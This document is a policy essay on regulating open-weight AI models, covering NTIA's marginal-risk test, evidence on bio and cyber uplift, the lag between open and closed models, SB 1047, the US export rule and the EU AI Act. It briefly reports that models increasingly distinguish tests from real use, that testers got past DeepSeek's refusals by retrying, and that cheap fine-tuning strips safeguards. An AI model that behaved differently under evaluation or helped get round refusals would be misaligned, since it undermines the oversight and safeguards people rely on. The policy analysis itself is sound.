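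NTIA expected open weights to do little to increase competition among the companies that train the largest models, because training is so expensive. GPT-4 had cost around $100 million to train. Meta was on course to spend about $7 billion on chips in 2024, whereas a proposed public computing resource for American researchers would have cost $2.6 billion over six years. Open weights do more for competition among products built on models. A start-up that uses them avoids the cost of training, can change cloud providers easily and need not fear that a larger competitor will cut off its access.

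The agency also saw a risk that open weights would make the market look more competitive than it is, since a few companies would still control most of the computing power. A dominant company can strengthen its position by giving a model away, because other developers then build around its technology.

### Small steps that add up

Comparing each new model only with weights already released can miss risk that builds up over several releases. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2 in 100 untrained people could complete a certain dangerous laboratory task using only the Internet, and that officials block any model that would raise this figure by more than 3 percentage points over what is already available. If developers then publish ten models in turn, each adding 2 points, officials would block none of them, and the figure would rise to 22 in 100.

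| Release | Success rate before | Success rate after | Added by this release | Total added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 4% | 6% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 20% | 22% | 2 points | 20 points |

In this example, officials approve every release, and the success rate ends up eleven times as high as it began, although they would have blocked a single model that caused the same increase. The total increase is the increase from each release multiplied by the number of releases, so limiting the increase from each release does not limit the total unless the number of releases is also limited.

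Officials could avoid this by always measuring from the original 2 percent, in which case they would block the second release. But if a foreign company published a model that raised the success rate to 10 percent, officials following this rule would have to block every later American model of equal ability, although doing so would protect hardly anyone. NTIA compared new models with released ones to learn what a restriction could still achieve. That comparison is reasonable for a decision on one model, but a government also needs to know how far the risk has risen overall, so it could track both the marginal and the total increase.

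NTIA saw part of the problem. It warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one, and said governments should manage the risks of open and closed models alike. The three conditions do not put this warning into practice, because under them a model no more dangerous than its predecessors adds no marginal risk. The report's appendix comes closer to a remedy with its sample indicators, which NTIA offered only as an illustration. They use absolute levels, such as how much education a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, so they would detect a slow rise in risk.

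The timing of evidence is harder to fix. Most researchers study models that are already public, so their results are little help in predicting what the next one will be able to do. NTIA admitted that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a developer had released the model. Its test therefore favours release whenever the risks are unknown, even though not knowing the risks is not evidence of safety. The agency's best answer was to study the strongest closed models for early signs of what open models would be able to do months or years later.

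Two years later, Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations of open models still lack a systematic baseline for comparison. They add that even a good comparison on the day of release doesn't account for users later fine-tuning the model and weakening its protections. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get around its safeguards. Testing before release has also become less reliable because leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

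### What the evidence shows now

In February 2026, a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, provided the laboratory evidence that had been missing in 2024. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the Internet, and the other could also use leading language models. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the group with AI had completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

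These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the Internet group to about 6 in favour of the AI group. This rules out a very large benefit from AI but not a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing in a dish), 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the Internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The result supports NTIA's caution about weapons uplift for beginners using models of mid-2025. It does not show how much later models help beginners, or how much any model helps trained biologists.

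Developers have since rated their own models as more dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability, also as a precaution. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) went further, stating that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

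The cyber ratings rose faster. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cyber capability at launch. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in "Critical", its highest category.

Companies assign these ratings themselves, and they give a precautionary rating when they cannot rule out a danger, even if they have not measured one. The trial and the ratings also do not contradict each other, because they concern different models and, in part, different people. But the ratings change the comparison between open and closed models. In 2024 an open model that matched the best closed one seemed to add little risk, because NTIA believed that neither could help much with a weapon. The rated models are all closed, and their developers rely on safeguards to keep most users from accessing dangerous abilities. An open model with the same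 abilities would lack dependable safeguards, so its marginal risk would be larger than the 2024 comparison suggested.

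## The Commerce Department's recommendation: monitor, and keep restrictions in reserve

NTIA found no clear case for restricting open weights, but also no grounds for ruling restrictions out. In the last part of its report, it therefore recommended that developers stay free to publish weights while the government monitored open and closed models for signs of danger and kept the option of restricting some kinds of model later.

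### Three options

The agency compared restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them.

The government could ban the publication of certain weights, control their export, require firms to hold a licence before receiving them, or restrict even access through a website. NTIA thought such rules might keep models trained on biological data away from would-be attackers and stop rival states from building on published weights. But they would also reduce outside scrutiny, slow research on safety and bias, and perhaps drive investment and talent abroad. If other countries kept publishing equally capable models, Americans would face these drawbacks and the risk would remain. Rules for specific classes of model would do less damage than broad ones, but a narrow rule can miss harmful models. For example, one based on the executive order's definition would not cover the small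 image models that people use to make child sexual abuse material.

Monitoring meant gathering test results, audits and data from developers and hosting platforms, and hiring people who could act on this information. Officials could then target specific risks while the public kept the benefits of open models. The main drawback was the cost to the government and to the companies, especially small ones, that would have to supply information. Companies might also have to reveal trade secrets. NTIA conceded that a badly run programme could spend public money without reducing the risks much.

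The government could accept openness by leaving the matter to industry, or promote it by favouring open models in subsidies and government purchasing. Doing little would burden developers least, and active support might help reverse the shift of AI research from universities to companies. However, a hands-off government would learn less about the risks. If a model offered new ways to attack a network or make a weapon, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use it.

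NTIA recommended monitoring, along with some subsidies for openness. It argued that the evidence did not yet support restrictions and that a ban would make better evidence harder to collect, because researchers and regulators learn from published models. It also stressed that monitoring preserved the option of restricting models in future, but this is true only of models that developers have not yet published, because a release is permanent. The recommendation therefore depends on officials noticing a dangerous ability before it appears in an open model.

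### From evidence to action

NTIA's *Recommendations*, the chapter that describes the procedure, divides the work into collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it.

To collect evidence, the government would encourage audits of closed models and require them where it had the authority. Auditing closed models would help because open models will probably be able to do later what the best closed models can do now. The government would also decide which open models needed testing before release. For each risk, officials would choose one or more indicators, set a threshold for each and list possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to act on systems outside itself, or social, such as how easily people can buy a certain material.

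Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. NTIA warned them against relying on a model's size. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which came out after the executive order, outperformed Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the older model had enough parameters to meet the order's definition. The agency listed ten factors to consider, including training compute, the quality of the training data, the number of people using the model and its results on particular tasks.

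Crossing a threshold would only require officials to consider acting. To restrict access to a model, they would have to find that its marginal risks "substantially outweigh" its marginal benefits. The government could then forbid any public access, allow the developer to offer only a hosted version, or order hosting sites to remove the weights. NTIA expected that measures other than restricting model weights would often reduce risk more. Its examples included controls on dangerous materials, email filters that catch phishing, and better moderation on social media.

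### The weapons example

An appendix applies the procedure to one risk, that AI models will let more people make a weapon and let them do it in smaller teams. The indicators are how much education a person would need to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. Evaluators would start by testing leading open and closed models, with experts judging how much the models helped. The two answers together lead to a cell in a grid of possible responses:

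| Source of materials | Average person | Specialised bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
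| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

The "models" option restricts open weights and access to closed models for a specific class of model. The "materials" option restricts the materials themselves, and the "fine-tuning" option places security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with sensitive data, such as biological data.

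In NTIA's example, someone with a specialised master's degree can use a language model to make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions. The government should then consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the law already required both sellers and buyers to have licences, the same person would fall in the bottom row, and the government would do nothing. If an average person could make the weapon despite those licences, restricting models would be the only option left, presumably because the government had already regulated the materials.

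NTIA offered the grid to illustrate a method, not to propose real thresholds. It would still be hard to apply to the evidence that developers now produce, because it has no entry for a danger that the developer can neither confirm nor rule out. Anthropic, for example, tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make a weapon. A model that definitely gave such help would probably belong in the bachelor's column, where every cell calls for action.

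Restricting weights works well only if evaluators find the dangerous ability in a closed model first. Once an open model has it, the government can still restrict materials, but controls on fine-tuning closed models would not affect copies of the open model already in circulation.

### Structured access in the report

NTIA treated structured access mainly as something the government might impose later. Such a regime would determine who could run a model, fine-tune it or build it into other products. Officials could specify which of a model's abilities to offer, how, and to whom, an idea NTIA took from Shevlane's 2022 paper. The agency also cited RAND's comment that structured access usually means a programming interface. OpenAI made the access decisions itself when it used this approach with GPT-3, whereas NTIA was considering a system in which the government would make or at least guide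 those decisions.

The report also discusses structured access for researchers. In its background chapter, NTIA cites Shevlane for the idea of giving weights to vetted researchers but not to the public. In the recommendations, it describes researcher access as a way to promote openness when a model might be dangerous but officials know too little about it, citing a 2023 paper by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager on the access that outside researchers need. Both descriptions are accurate, because structured access is more restrictive than publishing a model's weights but more open than keeping the model closed. NTIA wanted the government to begin work immediately on access to certain closed models.

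NTIA also raises the possibility of requiring staged release. It cites Solaiman's estimate that studying a model's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years, and a comment by Anthony Barrett, who urged developers to begin with controlled access and publish the weights only after enough time had passed without substantial harm. The government could also review a model's licence before release, though NTIA admits that licence restrictions can be hard to enforce.

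### Would restrictions survive in court?

NTIA thought existing export-control law or a new act of Congress might support restrictions, but it did not examine the government's powers in detail. Several commenters also objected to restrictions, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech could cover the publication of weights.

The argument goes back to the 1990s, when the United States controlled exports of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it, and the State Department refused permission for both. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled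 first. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have followed its reasoning. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court applied the First Amendment to a program that unlocked DVDs but upheld an order against distributing it. So even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict them.

Both sides compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs after converting the source code. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), which NTIA quotes, argues that weights communicate information to a computer, as object code does, and that people have a protected interest in publishing them. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, draws the opposite conclusion in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He points out that the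 appeals court in Bernstein's case expressly declined to rule on object code. The court protected source code because people also write it for each other to read. Nobody can read a list of several billion numbers that way, and even experts must run the model or analyse it by computer to learn what it does.

Rozenshtein also answers the claim that weights are expressive because they convey information about themselves. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor. Handing over a new padlock may be the best way to teach someone how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. If conveying information about itself were enough to make an object speech, the First Amendment would cover almost everything.

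This argument is persuasive on whether publishing weights sends a message from one person to another. Rozenshtein is less certain about the rights of people who want to use a model. He concedes that limits on sharing weights might violate those rights if they stopped people from using the model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game even though its object code is not protected. He replies that most people don't need the weights, because they use closed models or reach models through the cloud. His reply doesn't cover anyone who needs a private copy, such as a hospital that cannot send its records elsewhere.

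Later writers have disagreed about this point. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that models have no intentions, so their outputs are not speech and users have no free-speech right to receive them. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. He also argues that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and designs safeguards. The courts had not settled the matter by July 2026. That month, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi quoted the policy analyst Dean Ball asking who outside the AI companies could bring a suitable case.

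NTIA suggested that a restriction would face fewer legal challenges if it were based on something other than expression, such as a model's proven ability to evade human control. By that reasoning, a restriction based on the appendix's weapons example would be one of the harder ones to defend, because the danger comes from a chatbot explaining something to a person.

### The policymaking runway

NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between leading closed models gaining an ability and open models matching it. During that time, officials can see which ability is coming to open models and act before anyone can download a model that has it. Commenters in 2024 mostly guessed that this gap was between six and 18 months.

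Better measurements of the lag now exist. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated it twice. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a range based on outside data in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, then published its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

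| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Outside data, published December 2025 | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Cyber tests, open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
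| AISI | Cyber tests, open models of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from method. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it takes the best open model then available and finds the last date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. This test favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resamplings of the data. When Epoch required open models to score higher outright, the lag for 2026 rose from four months to six.

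For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. On the stricter test, Kimi was therefore at least five months behind, but the uncertainty in both scores is larger than the gap between them.

Epoch expects its estimates to be too short, if anything. Developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, and companies with closed models do not always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It cautions that the private results may exaggerate the gap when testers use outside providers that run the open models badly. CAISI's longer estimate may also reflect its choice of tests. According to Digital Today, CAISI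 used nine benchmarks in five areas and found DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

AISI's tests are narrower but closer to the dangers that worried NTIA. Its researchers gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The researchers also had the models attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in the attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they lack the active defenders that a real attacker would face.

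The open models were cheaper and easier to misuse. At advertised prices, a full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

### Too short for a new rule

The recent estimates of the average lag all leave little time for ordinary rulemaking. The executive order allowed nine months just for NTIA's report, and the Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose its reporting rule, which it never put into force. A government that began designing a restriction when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability would probably still be drafting it when an open model caught up. The procedure could work in four to eight months only if officials had already agreed on the thresholds, secured the legal authority and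 written the rule. NTIA admitted that the government did not have "the capacity to monitor and effectively respond to" many of the risks. Testing closed models before their release would give officials some more time, but only if the developers cooperated.

Even a quick response would be limited by jurisdiction. The open models in these 2026 tests came from Chinese companies, and American law cannot stop those companies from publishing weights in China. NTIA had recognised that restrictions would depend heavily on agreement between countries. American officials could still require American hosting sites to remove a model, but people could get it elsewhere.

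As AISI describes it, the delay is still useful to people defending computer systems, who can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have comparable models without safeguards. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. A lag of four to seven months would put open models at the same level between August and November 2026, though AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

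The government did build part of the monitoring that NTIA recommended. CAISI evaluated the open-weight models Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its estimate for DeepSeek directly measures the runway. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 together. Moonshot had briefly staged that release itself, making the model available on 16 July and planning to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the latest closed models.

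Other parts of the recommendation were lost or never carried out. NTIA had counted on the executive order's compulsory reports for evidence and on the order's hiring drive for expertise, but Trump revoked the order six months after NTIA's report came out. The government does not appear to have published a set of risks with thresholds and responses like the one in the appendix. CAISI can estimate how far an open model trails the best closed ones, but there is no public threshold for how small that gap must get before the government should act.

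## Two attempts at legal control: California's SB 1047 and the 2025 US export rule

In August 2024, a month after NTIA advised the federal government to keep monitoring open weights, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which could have barred a developer from publishing a model's weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the largest closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it before companies had to comply.

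### Which models SB 1047 covered

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly passed the final version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30–9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 costs $100 million. If the price halved, only runs above 2 × 10^26 would meet the cost condition, so the bill would have covered fewer models of a given size as computing became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the dollar amount would have changed only with inflation.

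No open-weight model was large enough at the time. The biggest well-known one, Meta's Llama 3.1, had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is less than two-fifths of the threshold. The companies that objected were worried about their next models.

### Duties and liability

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which the bill defined as one of the following:

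- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity

The developer could not make the model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm. Biden's executive order required only reporting and had no equivalent ban.

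The bill included a version of the marginal-risk test. It did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from another source. Other covered models did not qualify as sources, so a company could not defend a model that gave weapons instructions by showing that a rival's covered open model gave the same ones. This largely avoided the weakness in NTIA's test, under which each release can make the next one look harmless. However, models below the bill's threshold still counted as sources, which left a gap.

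California's attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The civil penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages. The attorney general had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties, so harm alone did not make it liable. The central duty was to take reasonable care, and a court could consider whether the developer's safety protocol was worse than those of its competitors. The bill also voided any contract term that shifted this liability to users, including terms in open-weight licences.

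### Why open-weight developers objected

Early drafts of SB 1047 defined a full shutdown to include a model's copies and derivatives. A company that has published its weights cannot switch off copies on other people's machines, so critics concluded that the bill would make open release illegal. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared someone could shut it down. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also argued that no company could safely publish weights if it might be held liable for what other people did with them.

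Legislators responded with several amendments. The final text limits the shutdown duty to training runs and to copies that the developer controls. The duty to report safety incidents likewise covers modified copies only if the developer controls them. In August legislators replaced a requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care. They also gave the open-source community one of nine seats on a new board that would approve changes to the thresholds.

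The amended bill set a threshold beyond which anyone who modified a model became responsible for it. The table shows how the rules apply to a published covered model.

| What someone does with the weights | Legal status of the result | Who counts as its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an exact copy | Derivative | The original company |
| Combines the model with other software | Derivative | The original company |
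| Fine-tunes it with 10^25 operations, at a cost of $12 million | Derivative | The original company |
| Fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $40 million | New covered model | Whoever fine-tuned it |
| Fine-tunes it for $200 to remove its refusals | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row reflects an apparent drafting mistake. The bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excludes cheap fine-tuning, which is how people usually remove safeguards. The legislature probably did not intend that, because the bill required developers to test for the effects of later modifications, expressly including those that remove safeguards.

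Wiener replied to the critics that the shutdown requirement applied only to models the developer still controlled, and that people could already sue a careless developer under ordinary negligence law. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* quotes him calling the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law commitments large AI companies had already made. Start-ups that could not spend $100 million on training, or $10 million on fine-tuning, would not count as developers under the bill.

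He was right about the shutdown, but the amendments only partly met the objection about liability. The duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases still applied to derivatives the developer did not control. If a company had published a model that could help attack a power grid but was trained to refuse such requests, anyone could have removed the refusals, and the company would have known this before release. It would have had great difficulty showing that it had taken reasonable care. A company whose model lacked that ability could have published it after documenting its tests. SB 1047 was therefore compatible with open weights in general, but probably not with publishing a model whose only protection was its safety training. The bill's supporters intended that restriction.

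### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that it regulated models by size and cost and ignored the risks of how people deploy them. In his veto message, he warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He did not discuss open weights in the message.

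Newsom's criticism of size as a measure has some support, since NTIA had given officials a similar warning. His preference for regulating deployment makes sense for a model that helps decide who gets a loan, but it does not suit the harms SB 1047 addressed, because someone planning a biological attack can use the same model that a school uses for homework. A developer that publishes weights also does not know where people will deploy them, so a rule about deployment would mostly bind users such as hospitals and banks rather than the publisher.

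In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information when they release one, whether as a service or as a download. The largest developers must also describe how they secure unreleased weights. The law does not require a shutdown capability or forbid risky releases.

### An export licence for model weights

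The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Most of it dealt with the export of advanced chips. It also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technology that can need an export licence. The entry applied to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning.

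A company needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. The department would normally approve applications for 18 listed partners of the United States, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse the rest. Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could use an exception if they met security conditions. It let them store weights almost anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applied to models trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American export law.

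The export rule required no new licence for using a model through an app or programming interface. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, by contrast, treated access itself as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted foreign customers to be able to use the best models without possessing the weights, and said the controls would spread those models "in a structured, staged manner". This made structured access part of trade policy, but with a different aim from Shevlane's original proposal. Shevlane wanted providers to control what users did, whereas the export rule was meant to control which countries held the weights and left the terms of use to the company.

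### A threshold that open models could raise

Two notes to 4E091 dealt with open weights. Note 1 excluded "published" weights. Note 2 excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than the number, N, needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. The control therefore began at 10^26 operations or N, whichever was higher. Note 1 also excluded privately fine-tuned versions of published weights if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of N, whichever was higher.

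| N, for the best published model | Control on closed models begins at | Fine-tuning allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

The department reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. The rule therefore applied marginal-risk reasoning. Oddly, this meant that any company in the world, including a Chinese one, could loosen American export controls by publishing a stronger model, and nothing in the rule would tighten in response.

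Note 2 was also hard to apply. The rule's preamble describes the excluded models as "less powerful" than the best open one, but the note compares amounts of computation. The department believed that closed developers' secret methods got more ability out of the same computation. A closed model could therefore be stronger than the best open one and still be exempt because it took fewer operations to train. The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were supposed to determine the threshold using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.

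### The same model, closed and published

Take again an American company whose trillion-parameter model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and suppose no published model is as capable.

4E091 applies to the weights while the company keeps them private. The company may store a copy in its own data centre in Brazil if it follows the security conditions, but it needs a licence to give a copy to a Brazilian company. The department will presumably refuse that licence because Brazil is not a listed partner. The Brazilian company can still use the model through the American company's interface.

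If the company instead posts the weights on a public website for anyone to copy, they are published and 4E091 no longer applies. The company needs no licence and doesn't have to notify anyone. The Brazilian company can download the weights, and so can a Chinese military laboratory. If the model is now the best open one, the threshold for closed models also rises to about 1.2 × 10^26, and a rival can export slightly smaller closed models freely.

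So the company would have needed permission to share the weights with one foreign firm, but not with everyone.

### The department's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It concluded that "for now" the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. The beneficiaries it named included small research groups that study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small firms that had built many of the leading translation apps on open models. Governments and independent researchers could also examine open models for dangers. The bureau cited NTIA's report and promised to keep monitoring.

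The department justified its controls on closed models by arguing that a terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's abilities permanently, and that after a single leak further copying would be difficult to stop. Both points apply at least as strongly to deliberate publication. Controlling closed weights while excluding published ones was consistent only while open models remained clearly weaker, and the rule made no provision for when that changed. If a company had published a model trained with well over 10^26 operations, the exclusion would have applied automatically, and the department would have had to write a new rule to restrict the next one.

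The exclusion had a practical justification. No open model was above the threshold at the time, so controlling published weights would have drawn opposition from universities and companies without restricting any existing model.

### Withdrawal in May 2025

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the framework would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The complaint about status was mainly about chip quotas, and the exemption for open weights did not visibly influence the decision. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule, said it would formalise the rescission in the Federal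 Register and planned to issue a replacement. In June 2026, on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former official Chris McGuire said the administration was still "not enforcing" the Biden-era controls on exporting models.

### Why export law usually leaves published technology alone

The exclusion for 4E091 follows a long-standing principle in American export regulations, which treat published technology and software as outside their scope. Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, something is published when it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, and posting it on an open website is enough. The principle lets scientists publish papers and programmers share code without a licence. It is also practical, since a licence requirement can't keep public information from foreign buyers.

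That definition may not cover some open-weight models. Llama 2's licence, for example, excludes very large companies, and whether such terms count as restrictions on further dissemination is a legal question that the framework's preamble did not address. The preamble only contrasted published weights with weights that "have not been made publicly available".

The principle has exceptions. The framework reprints an older note stating that the government controls encryption software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". Published encryption software stays under control unless it meets special conditions. In 2020 the department made another exception for files that a 3D printer can use to make a gun, which stay under control even when posted online. In both cases officials treated a file as a working tool rather than something to read, and they could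 treat model weights the same way.

A later administration could therefore restrict the publication of weights by amending its own regulations, and it might be able to do so quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the framework without first asking for public comments, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual procedure. That speed would help if policymakers had only a few months to act. But requiring a licence before publication would invite a free-speech challenge like those the encryption rules provoked.

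Such a rule would have to take effect before weights are uploaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. An American company would probably obey a licensing requirement. A Chinese company could ignore it, even if it had trained its model on chips covered by American law. The US government could punish the company by cutting off its chip supply, but people would already have copies of the weights.

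## The EU AI Act: exemptions for open-source models and their limits

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies to companies that publish model weights, whereas neither SB 1047 nor the American export rule ever constrained them. The Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it. It gives open-source developers several exemptions, most of which remove paperwork. The exemptions for models stop applying once a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

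### Systems and models

The Act regulates AI at two levels, models and systems. A model is the trained network, which the Act treats as a component. It becomes part of a system when somebody adds others, such as a user interface. Llama 3.1 is a model, and a website that uses it to rank job applicants is a system.

The rules for systems came first, and Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* explains that they work like product-safety law, with stricter requirements for riskier uses. Article 5 bans some practices, such as scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database. High-risk systems, which include tools for hiring or detecting exam fraud, must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy before they reach the market. Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are talking to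 a chatbot, and to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that a computer can detect them. Other systems face almost no new duties.

The European Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In practice, the Commission looks for training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video, according to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

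The exemptions are in the Act's articles, which are binding. The recitals at the front of the Act give the legislators' reasons, and courts use them to interpret the articles.

### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. These exceptions cover nearly everything the Act regulates in AI systems.

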